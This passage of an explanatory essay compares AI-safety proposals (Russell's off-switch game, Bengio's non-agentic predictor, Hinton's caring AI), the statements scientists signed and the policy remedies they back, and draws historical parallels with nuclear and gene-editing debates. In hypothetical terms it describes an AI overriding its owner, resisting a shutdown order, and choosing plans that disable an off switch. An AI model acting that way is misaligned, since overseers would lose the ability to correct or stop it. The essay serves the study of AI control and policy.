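Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a certain action is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it costs the owner 10 points. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

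0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the machine waits, and the owner allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does better by leaving the decision to the owner. The last column of the table assumes that the owner decides wrongly one time in five.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits for an owner who never errs | Waits for an owner who errs one time in five |
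|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

At 60 percent confidence the machine should wait even for an owner who makes mistakes, but at 90 percent it should, by its own calculation, ignore that owner. The design therefore works only while the machine is uncertain enough, and a machine that had studied people for years might become very confident and still be wrong. Developers could require it to obey the off switch regardless, but they would then be relying on an order rather than on the machine's uncertainty.

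Unlike Hinton, Russell explains why a machine would accept correction. But nobody has yet shown that his method works for a general-purpose model as large as today's, so it is still a theory of how an agent should reason.

### Remove goals, improve them or keep them uncertain

The three designs would lead to different behaviour in the same situation. Suppose an AI is about to order the release of a new vaccine that it expects to save a million lives, and an official orders it to stop and shut down.

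| | Bengio's predictor | Hinton's caring AI | Russell's uncertain AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal | None | People's welfare | People's preferences, which it has to learn |
| Response to the official | It has nothing to stop, because it only reported the vaccine's likely effects | It has a reason to resist, because it expects people to die | It treats the order as evidence that it may be wrong, and probably stops |
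| How the design could fail | Someone uses it to run an agent | Its care is fake, or misguided | It becomes too confident to listen |

An AI with strong maternal instincts might overrule people for their own good, as a mother takes scissors away from a toddler who wants to keep them. Russell wants to prevent this. Bengio's predictor would not care about anybody's good. LawZero says its training produces neither a flatterer nor a schemer, but does not produce "a saint" either. The predictor can estimate whether an action would break a moral principle without being attached to that principle. LawZero considers this an advantage, because a system that cares about outcomes has a reason to slant its answers, whereas Hinton sees the danger in a very intelligent system that does not care about people.

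The three proposals are incompatible as accounts of what the most capable AI should be like, because a system cannot have no goals and also want people to flourish. Developers could still combine them by giving different jobs to different systems. An agent of Russell's kind could propose actions, and Bengio's predictor could check them. Bengio's guardrail already uses something like Russell's uncertainty, since it considers several readings of a safety rule and can block an action that looks harmful under any reasonable one. This uncertainty is in the system that checks the agent, so it would protect people even if the agent were overconfident.

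### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could turn a predictor into an agent with a short program. The program could query Scientist AI for the probability that each of three plans would achieve a goal, and get back 20, 35 and 60 percent. It would carry out the first step of the third plan, then query Scientist AI again with the result. By repeating this process, the program and the predictor together would pursue the goal as an agent does, even though the predictor still had no goals.

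The predictor's honesty would not prevent this and could make the agent more effective. If disabling an off switch made a plan more likely to succeed, an accurate predictor would give a higher probability to the plan that included it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of goal-seeking could return when people ask the system for plans, and that someone could build such an agent unintentionally.

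Bengio's first reply is that a second copy of the system should estimate whether answering a question is likely to cause harm, and withhold the answer if it is. This should stop an ordinary customer who reaches the system through a company's website, but not a thief or a government with a copy of the model's file, because the check is in the code around the predictor and they could leave it out.

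He also argues that such an agent is easier to control than one whose goals are hidden. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code would handle any actions the system needs to take. An inspector could read the goal in that code, which nobody can reliably do with the billions of parameters in today's models. This is a real improvement for a careful developer, but it helps much less against one who wants a dangerous agent and will not show anyone the code.

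### Why companies prefer agents

Even a perfect predictor would have to compete with agents for customers. Suppose a company pays an engineer $200,000 a year. A predictor that made the engineer 30 percent more productive would be worth up to $60,000 a year to the company, while an agent that could do the whole job would be worth up to $200,000. AI companies want to sell the agent. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by Russell that human-level AI would be worth around $10 quadrillion, and much of that value presumably depends on AI working without supervision.

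Bengio argues that people don't need agents to enjoy AI's benefits. He points to science, where programs that only predict have already been very useful, for example in working out the shapes of proteins. Scientist AI could go further by suggesting which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories. People would carry out the experiment and add the result to the data, and the system would update its theories. This is a good answer for medical research, where human scientists want to stay involved anyway, but it is less convincing for customer service or programming, where the customer is paying for the actions themselves.

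He does not claim that the market will choose his design. In a January 2026 interview with Fortune, he acknowledged that the leading laboratories still invest in agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). LawZero plans to prove the method on a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or the laboratories to pay for a system as large as the frontier models. Anthropic has reportedly committed more than 2,000 times as much money to computing over the next decade as Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. If a guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks, LawZero probably cannot build one for the strongest agents without a laboratory's help or far more public money.

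### The law behind the design

A better design doesn't protect anyone from a company that declines to use it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical solutions alone could not deal with misuse or with people who turn the system into an agent, and they asked for legislation, regulation and international treaties. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio called for technical solutions that make AI safe by design, "guaranteed by international agreements".

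Such a law could require an independent guardrail on every agent above a certain capability. Inspectors would have to examine how a company uses its models as well as the models themselves, because the same model can serve as a harmless predictor or as the core of an agent. They would need to see which tools the model can reach, what code surrounds it, and which actions the guardrail blocked. The law would also have to set the limit on acceptable risk, because a company that lost customers whenever its guardrail blocked a useful action would be tempted to raise the limit.

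Like a pause, such a law would be weak if only one country adopted it. Bengio and colleagues believe that only global coordination can end the race between developers, and hope that Scientist AI would make such coordination easier. A government that agreed to give up general-purpose agents could still have new medicines and better forecasts, so it would give up less than under a general halt. This is probably the best political argument for the design, but it depends on showing governments a working system, which LawZero does not have yet.

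Bengio and colleagues also expect that treaties would reduce the danger from rogue agents but not remove it. They think humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent of its own as a defence. One task they propose for Scientist AI is to help researchers find out whether it is possible to build one.

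## Where the demands overlap and where they conflict

Bengio asks for a new AI design, and for laws and treaties to back it up. Most of the scientists who warn of catastrophe have also supported several remedies, sometimes just weeks apart. The table shows which documents eight of them signed, wrote or publicly backed.

| Document | Hinton | Bengio | Russell | Yao | Zhang | Tegmark | Hendrycks | Yudkowsky |
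|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | – | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Refused |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| Oxford dialogue, October 2023 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Paper on extreme risks, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
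| Appeal for SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Venice dialogue, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 | Attended | ? | Attended | Attended | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
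| Paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A dash means the person did not sign or was not an author, and a question mark means their support is unconfirmed. IDAIS lists Hinton, Yao and Russell as participants in the Shanghai meeting, but they may not have signed its statement. Of the other scientists, Christiano signed the *Statement on AI Risk* and Soares signed the superintelligence statement. Aguirre leads the institute that published the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, but whether he signed either is unconfirmed.

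A missing signature is not a sign of opposition. Hinton still worked for Google in March 2023, most scientists were not at the dialogues, and nobody can sign a paper they did not help to write. Yudkowsky is the only person in the table who refused to sign, and he did so because he thought the pause letter's demands did not go far enough.

Bengio backed at least eleven of the twelve documents, and Hinton and Russell at least nine each. The same few people have therefore asked for red lines, licences and a prohibition, rather than splitting into camps with rival petitions. Sometimes they have asked for several remedies at once. In Shanghai, for example, the scientists wanted developers to prove their systems safe, an international body to help verify red lines, and new systems that are safe by design.

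But signing a statement shows only that someone prefers it to having no statement. Soares, for example, signed a sentence he would have written differently. The table is therefore better evidence of what these scientists will accept than of what they want most. A minister who received all twelve documents would still not know which remedy to try first.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it restrains | At what stage | Who enforces it | What lifts it |
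|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023 letter) | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Before training | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | The end of the six months |
| Pacing (Amodei) | The speed of progress at the frontier | Before training and internal use | A government, with evaluators inside each company | The end of a wait, or proof that a model meets a safety threshold |
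| Prohibition (2025 statement) | Developing superintelligence | During development | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Treaty on computing power (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Before training | American and Chinese inspectors, at first | Conditions left open |
| Deterrence (Hendrycks) | A rival's bid for superintelligence | During the project | Rival states, by sabotage | Not specified |
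| Red lines | A list of uses and behaviours | From development to use | National regulators and an international body | Nothing |
| Containment (2026 letter) | Connecting cyber-capable models to outside networks | During testing | An international body | Not specified |
| Licensing | Training or releasing powerful models | Before training (Bengio) or release (Hinton) | A regulator | A convincing safety case |
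| Liability | Nothing directly, but it makes harm expensive | After harm | Courts and insurers | Nothing |
| Non-agentic AI | Giving the most capable systems goals | During design | The developer, or inspectors if a law requires it | Not specified |

The demands overlap most in the third and fourth columns. All the remedies except liability apply before a catastrophe, and most need someone outside the company to know what is happening inside it. An inspector who can read training records would be useful for pacing, a treaty, red lines or a licence. The demands differ most in the last column. Depending on the remedy, a developer might have to wait for a date, a regulator's decision or the agreement of a whole profession.

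### Which remedies fit together

Remedies combine most easily when they apply at different stages. A government could require a developer to get a licence before training, keep the model off the internet during tests and pay for any harm after release. Red lines also fit with licensing, since the regulator can use them to decide what to look for. Aguirre already proposes combining a cap on computing power with strict liability for dangerous systems below the cap.

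Other remedies make more sense as steps in one plan. The signatories of the pause letter wanted six months to set up auditors and regulators, who would continue their work afterwards. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a pause would last until a new department can issue charters. The computing treaty would start with hotlines and confidential reports and add binding limits later. Each plan depends on having enough time to get past the first step, and the scientists disagree about whether there is enough.

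Governments cannot adopt both a treaty halt and a plan to keep building at a slower pace. Suppose a company has just trained a model with 5×10^26 FLOP, about the estimate for Grok 4. Under Amodei's plan, the company would test the model, wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, and then use it to help build a stronger one. Under the treaty, the company could not have trained it at all. A compromise cap of 10^26 FLOP would satisfy neither side. It would stop the company from training another model of that size, which Amodei wants to allow, but would still permit models trained with up to 100 times the compute that the treaty's drafters consider safe.

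The two sides also disagree about building capable models to study safety. Amodei thinks researchers need such models, whereas the treaty's drafters think building them is the danger. The treaty's halt could still follow Amodei's plan, since he has said he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both sides would first have to agree on what evidence should trigger the halt.

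Amodei also wants to protect the American lead over China by restricting chip sales, whereas the treaty makes the two countries joint leaders. A Chinese government might be reluctant to sign with a country that is trying to keep it behind, or it might sign sooner to stop the gap from growing.

There are two smaller conflicts. The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill is incompatible with the conditional ban in the 2025 statement, and Bengio's proposal for AI without goals is incompatible with Hinton's proposal for AI that cares about people.

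### Hinton's three positions

Hinton signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. In the podcast of 6 October 2026, he said that AI development would not stop and asked for an approval process like the one for drugs. According to Huxiu, he had just attended a closed briefing for US senators, and the idea he liked best there was that companies should prove a product safe before selling it. He said the choice between racing ahead and stopping was unrealistic. He gave Amodei's September plan an A, and Amodei an A+ for the courage to propose it in public.

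These positions are consistent. The prohibition Hinton wants covers only superintelligence, while his remark that AI will not stop is a prediction about the whole technology. People also often support rules they do not expect to get. For the models that companies will keep making, he wants governments to require approval.

It can also be sensible to spend more effort on the weaker remedy. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points but has a 5 percent chance of becoming law, while approval would cut it by three points and has a 30 percent chance. The expected benefits are

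ban: 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points; approval: 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 points.

Someone who believed these invented figures would campaign for approval and still sign a petition for the ban.

Hinton's other remarks suggest he thinks this way. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports that he said in the Guardian interview that humanity might have been better off without AI, but "my gut is that we're still in control". He thinks governments may not regulate AI properly until after a serious incident, such as an attack on banks or power stations. He compared this to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

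However, approval before release would not achieve the prohibition's purpose. A company could build a superintelligence, keep it for its own research and never apply for approval. A regulator who weighed benefits against harms could also approve a superintelligence that most people did not want, which the 2025 statement would rule out. To close both gaps, Hinton would have to call for a law that requires permission before training, as Bengio does, and also some form of public consent. His record doesn't show whether he would give up the prohibition in exchange for a good approval law, and a legislator might want to ask him.

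### One hundred scientists

People can disagree about the best remedy and still support a common demand. The table illustrates this with an invented group of 100 scientists who all accept the diagnosis. The second column gives their first choices, and the other columns show how many would accept each of three possible laws. The mildest law would only require companies to report dangerous incidents and admit outside inspectors.

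| First choice | Scientists | Accept reports and inspectors | Accept licences to train | Accept a treaty halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halt | 30 | 28 | 27 | 30 |
| Licences to train | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8 |
| Pacing | 20 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Red lines | 15 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Non-agentic design | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **98** | **83** | **47** |

Almost all the scientists support inspectors, but no remedy is the favourite of more than 30 of them. A journalist could accurately report either agreement or division, depending on the question asked. They can agree on this point because a halt, a licence and a speed limit would all need inspectors, so almost nobody has to give up a first choice.

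This stops working if some of them think that the mild law would replace the strong one. Suppose the 30 supporters of a halt believe that a treaty has a 10 percent chance and would cut the risk by eight points, which gives an expected benefit of 0.8 points. Reports and inspectors alone would cut the risk by 0.3 points. But politicians might then feel that they had dealt with the problem, and the chance of a treaty might fall to 5 percent. The expected benefit would be

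0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7 points.

On these figures, supporters of a halt should oppose the mild law, and if all 30 did, its support would fall from 98 to 70. If inspectors cut the risk by half a point instead, the total would be almost 0.9, and supporters of a halt should back the law. So whether a minimum demand unites people depends partly on whether they see it as a first step toward a stronger one or a substitute for it.

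A minimum demand also can't settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether the government should let a company begin a large training run in January. The inspectors can tell the government what the company is planning, but 47 of the scientists would accept a halt and 53 would not.

Outside this example, inspection and shared standards have wide support. Amodei and Altman have promised to admit evaluators, the October letter asks for a registry of incidents, and almost all the researchers in the 2025 interviews on automated research favoured transparency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an international standards body for new models, an idea that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed, as Gold reported. Some of these people might change their minds if the body could refuse a model.

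### What 22 authors could recommend together

Chan, Winter and colleagues came close to such a minimum demand in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper of 28 September 2026. They warn that AI could speed up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. The 22 names on the paper include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

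The argument begins with how many researchers AI could add. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models produce). In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the few thousand a frontier company now employs. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower than 20 million.

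More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas become harder to find. The paper expresses this balance as a number *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and if it is below 1, progress gradually fades. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With average values, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine of them take

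4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be at least ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation applies only once AI can do all the research, and it leaves out shortages of chips and data. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range extends below 1, where there would be no explosion, so Chan and colleagues say only that an explosion is possible.

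They agree on three priorities for governments. The first is to find out how far companies have automated their research, through compulsory reports and perhaps auditors based inside them. The second is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. They want governments to consider limits on how fast capabilities may grow, isolated test environments, options to pause particular work in a data centre, and tools to verify future agreements. The third is to prepare society, with emergency plans, better defences against biological attacks and safeguards on governments' own use of AI.

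This list includes a first step for nearly every camp. Limits on growth resemble Amodei's pacing, and isolated environments resemble the containment that scientists asked for two weeks later. The computing treaty's drafters would welcome the verification tools. Chan and colleagues even suggest that countries clarify whether they would deter one another, which is close to Hendrycks's plan.

They could sign together because few of these measures are firm demands. In the paper, governments "should urgently" pursue the three priorities but "should consider" most of the specific measures. The paper does not propose a ban on superintelligence, a pause of a set length, a cap on computing power, licences, liability or non-agentic AI, and it gives no figure for how fast capabilities may grow. Some of this caution may come from the paper's concern that a government could use badly written rules to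 slow every company except a favoured one.

The agreement covers what governments should know and which tools they should have ready, but leaves open when to use them. Ten days after the paper appeared, Bengio asked the staff of frontier companies to consider leaving. He wants people to stop working on automated research, and Pachocki leads such work, but both can agree that a government should measure it.

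### Why one diagnosis leads to several remedies

Disagreements about AI risk seem to come more from predictions than from values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined the opinions of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast up to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's opinions about AI into premises, and a third combined the results. The study sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

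The models then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where each pair first differed. About 40 percent of these disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and only 11 percent about values. In one pair, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

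The study is limited because one host chose the guests, and people do not always give their real reasons in an interview. About three quarters of the guests' conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer, though two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists, not people who share a diagnosis but disagree about the remedy. Their result suggests where to look for the causes of disagreement about the remedy, but does not measure them.

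Estimates of the risk only partly explain which policies these scientists support. Hendrycks once put the risk at over 80 percent, yet he prefers deterrence to a moratorium. Amodei rejects a halt, though he sees a one in four chance that things go very badly. Hinton signed a call for a prohibition, though his estimate was lower, at 10 to 20 percent, and covered only extinction. The estimate matters most when it is extreme. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, so he has little reason to worry about the drawbacks of a halt.

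Whether the control problem can be solved seems to matter more. Amodei thinks developers can solve it with more time, so he wants to slow them down while they work. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think today's methods can succeed, so they believe slowing the same work would only delay the disaster. Bengio hopes a different design can succeed.

The choice then depends on how soon scientists expect dangerous systems and what they expect other states to do. Hinton thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare, according to Huxiu, whereas negotiating a treaty could take much longer. Someone who expects dangerous systems in ten years has time to build institutions first, but someone who expects them in two might prefer an order that a president can give tomorrow, even if it binds only one country. The treaty's drafters believe the United States and China could check on each other, while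 Hendrycks doubts that either would keep its promise.

Scientists' public requests depend partly on what they think is politically possible. A scientist who wants strong measures may ask for weaker ones, as Bengio, Hinton and Russell did when they supported SB 1047.

The disagreement is also partly about values, because Bengio rejects risks that Amodei accepts, and more evidence would not necessarily resolve it. Evidence could help with the dispute about time, because the reports that Chan and colleagues want from companies would improve estimates of *r*. But no report from a laboratory can show whether China or the United States would keep to a treaty.

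## Earlier scientists who split over remedies

In October 1949 American nuclear scientists also had to guess what a rival would do. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. Adding cheap fuel can increase its power almost without limit.

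### The hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Its use would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale, and they all hoped nobody would develop it. In the same report they recommended more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

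The committee members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the weapon. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" and that American restraint would set an example. If the Soviet Union built the weapon and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs.

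Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. Their remedy was milder because it was conditional on the pledge, but they used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

The Atomic Energy Commission's five members also split. Their memorandum to President Harry Truman that November, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), set out their own recommendations and those of the advisers.

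| Who | What to do first | If the Soviet Union does not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Six advisers, including Oppenheimer | Renounce the weapon | Still do not build it |
| Fermi and Rabi | Offer to renounce it if the Soviet Union does too | The promise no longer applies |
| Commissioners Lilienthal and Pike | Announce a decision against building it now | Not specified |
| Commissioner Smyth | Announce the same decision and offer new talks | Review the decision early |
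| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Negotiate in secret | Build it, if the military agrees, and say so publicly |

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. He did not first ask the Soviet Union for a pledge, so he adopted neither the conditional proposals nor the unconditional one.

The split among the advisers probably did not determine Truman's decision. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the committee's opposition unanimous in the subtitle of his history and judges it basically correct (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). All eight did oppose starting an all-out effort. But the commissioners told Truman that "several scientists have become missionaries for the project". The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were among them, and they had allies in Congress and the armed forces. Truman reportedly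 asked his closest advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb, and decided within minutes of hearing that they could.

The six advisers may still have weakened their case by proposing an unconditional promise not to build the weapon. Gordon Dean objected that renouncing it would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. That is a serious objection to an unconditional promise, but a much weaker one to the promise Fermi and Rabi proposed, which would end if the other side refused to join. Had all eight advisers backed Fermi and Rabi, Dean, whose own plan also began with negotiations, would have had less to object to.

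Oppenheimer's opponents used the disagreement against him in 1954, at the hearing on his security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces part of the hearing. Oppenheimer testified that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. When the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him the sentence about never producing the bomb, Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme. Robb also attacked his claim of "surprising unanimity". The chemist Glenn Seaborg, a ninth member who was in Europe during the meeting, had written beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

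The commission, now led by Lewis Strauss, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The committee's report was only part of the case against him, which also concerned his past links with communists. Both countries had already tested thermonuclear devices, and there was no norm against the hydrogen bomb.

### Nuclear testing

Fallout gave scientists another chance. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than planned, and its radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People around the world began to worry about how the tests affected their health.

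In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. They asked for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, as a first step towards disarmament. They warned that fallout damaged health and heredity, and that more countries would acquire the bomb if testing continued. The physicist Edward Teller debated Pauling on television the following month. He argued that the harm from fallout was very small, that further tests would lead to "cleaner" bombs, and that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban.

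Their dispute about fallout was partly about how to describe the same quantity. Suppose that the tests raised each person's lifetime risk of a fatal cancer by 1 in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration. With a world population of three billion, they would cause

3,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 30,000 deaths.

Teller could call the risk to any one person tiny, Pauling could say that nuclear tests would kill tens of thousands, and both could be right. But they also disagreed about whether very small doses of radiation do any harm at all, which nobody could measure at the time. They were therefore divided over the danger as well as the remedy, unlike the AI scientists who agree about the danger.

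Politicians chose the scientists who suited them. In June 1957 Strauss accompanied Teller and Lawrence to meet President Dwight Eisenhower, who was considering a halt to testing. They told him that a few more years of tests could produce bombs with almost no fallout, and he hesitated. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, Eisenhower brought in new science advisers, who were more favourable to a ban. A Senate subcommittee later summoned Pauling and demanded the names of people who had helped to collect signatures, but he refused to give them.

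Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then asked the experts a narrower question, whether secret tests could be detected. Scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to answer it. They did not have to agree on whether a ban was desirable. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships, with inspectors to visit suspicious sites, could police a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and suspend American tests. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961.

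The technical agreement broke down before the pause in testing ended. New American data showed that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the experts in Geneva had assumed, so inspectors would confuse more of them with earthquakes. Albert Latter, a physicist who worked with Teller, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavern could muffle the explosion by a factor of up to 300. At that maximum, a 30-kiloton bomb would look like one of 0.1 kilotons. Few people expected anyone to dig such caverns on a large scale, but opponents of a ban could now say that the experts had already been wrong once.

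The governments argued about inspections until 1963, when the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that August bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. It allows them underground because the governments could not agree on inspections. Teller testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize.

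The norm against atmospheric testing took hold even though China and France had not signed the treaty, and the last known atmospheric test was China's in 1980. But the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground. The petitioners got what they wanted on fallout but very little disarmament. Governments would make a similar bargain over AI if they adopted only the containment rules that scientists asked for in October 2026, because those rules would leave companies free to develop stronger models.

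### Gene-edited children

The scientists who disagreed about heritable genome editing agreed on much more from the start. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo used to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. Somatic editing, which most scientists support, treats only the patient. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, developed in 2012, made both kinds of editing much easier.

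The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 said heritable gene editing would be irresponsible until researchers knew more about its safety and there was "broad societal consensus". These conditions closely resemble those in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council noticed experts had since moved from ruling the technique out until its risks were established to accepting it once they were. Both positions forbid the same things today, but researchers who hear the second are more likely to think about how to meet the condition.

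In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. To support his work, he had reportedly cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies that listed criteria for possible future trials. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, called his experiment irresponsible. They also wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" from the laboratory to clinical trials. The committee included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, and George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School.

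Other scientists thought it was the wrong time to plan for clinical use. In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including CRISPR's other inventor, Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in Nature for a moratorium. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reported that they wanted each government to declare publicly that it would allow no clinical use for about five years. Each country could then decide for itself, but it would first have to announce its plans, consult other countries and establish that its society broadly agreed.

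The reactions ranged from support for the moratorium to a demand for something stricter:

- Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, wanted the moratorium to start immediately, according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019).
- Doudna told BioCentury that a moratorium was "of indefinite length" and offered no path to responsible use. She had called for one herself in 2015, but now wanted enforceable rules, with penalties such as the loss of research funding.
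- Daley asked how long it should last and who would decide to lift it, in WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*.
- The Harvard geneticist George Church pointed out that existing laws in the United States and China were already stricter than the voluntary system in the proposal.
- Marcy Darnovsky, who heads the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, wanted a permanent ban.

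Church's and Darnovsky's views appear in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*. Doudna's complaint was not quite fair, because Lander and his colleagues had proposed both a length for the moratorium and a procedure for what would follow. Daley's second question was harder to answer, and critics ask the same question about a scientific consensus on superintelligence.

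The heads of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society took a position in between. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they shared the concerns but did not explicitly endorse a moratorium, and pointed to a commission that would define criteria for trials. One of them, Victor Dzau, told Scientific American that he fully supported the proposals. The camps were closer than their wording suggested, because Collins, Doudna and Darnovsky would all have told a fertility clinic in 2019 not to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The AI scientists do not agree on what to tell a company that wants to begin its next training run.

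### From the 2020 commission to the call for ten years

In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the commission, with members from ten countries, recommended that nobody attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses after that to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and to couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy child genetically related to them both.

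Very few couples meet that last condition. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease, so a clinic can test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Every embryo will have the disease only if both parents have it, and then the clinic has no healthy embryo to choose. A strict pathway would therefore have permitted very little, even after scientists had solved the safety problem.

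Professional bodies nevertheless softened their language. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) notes that in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable genome editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

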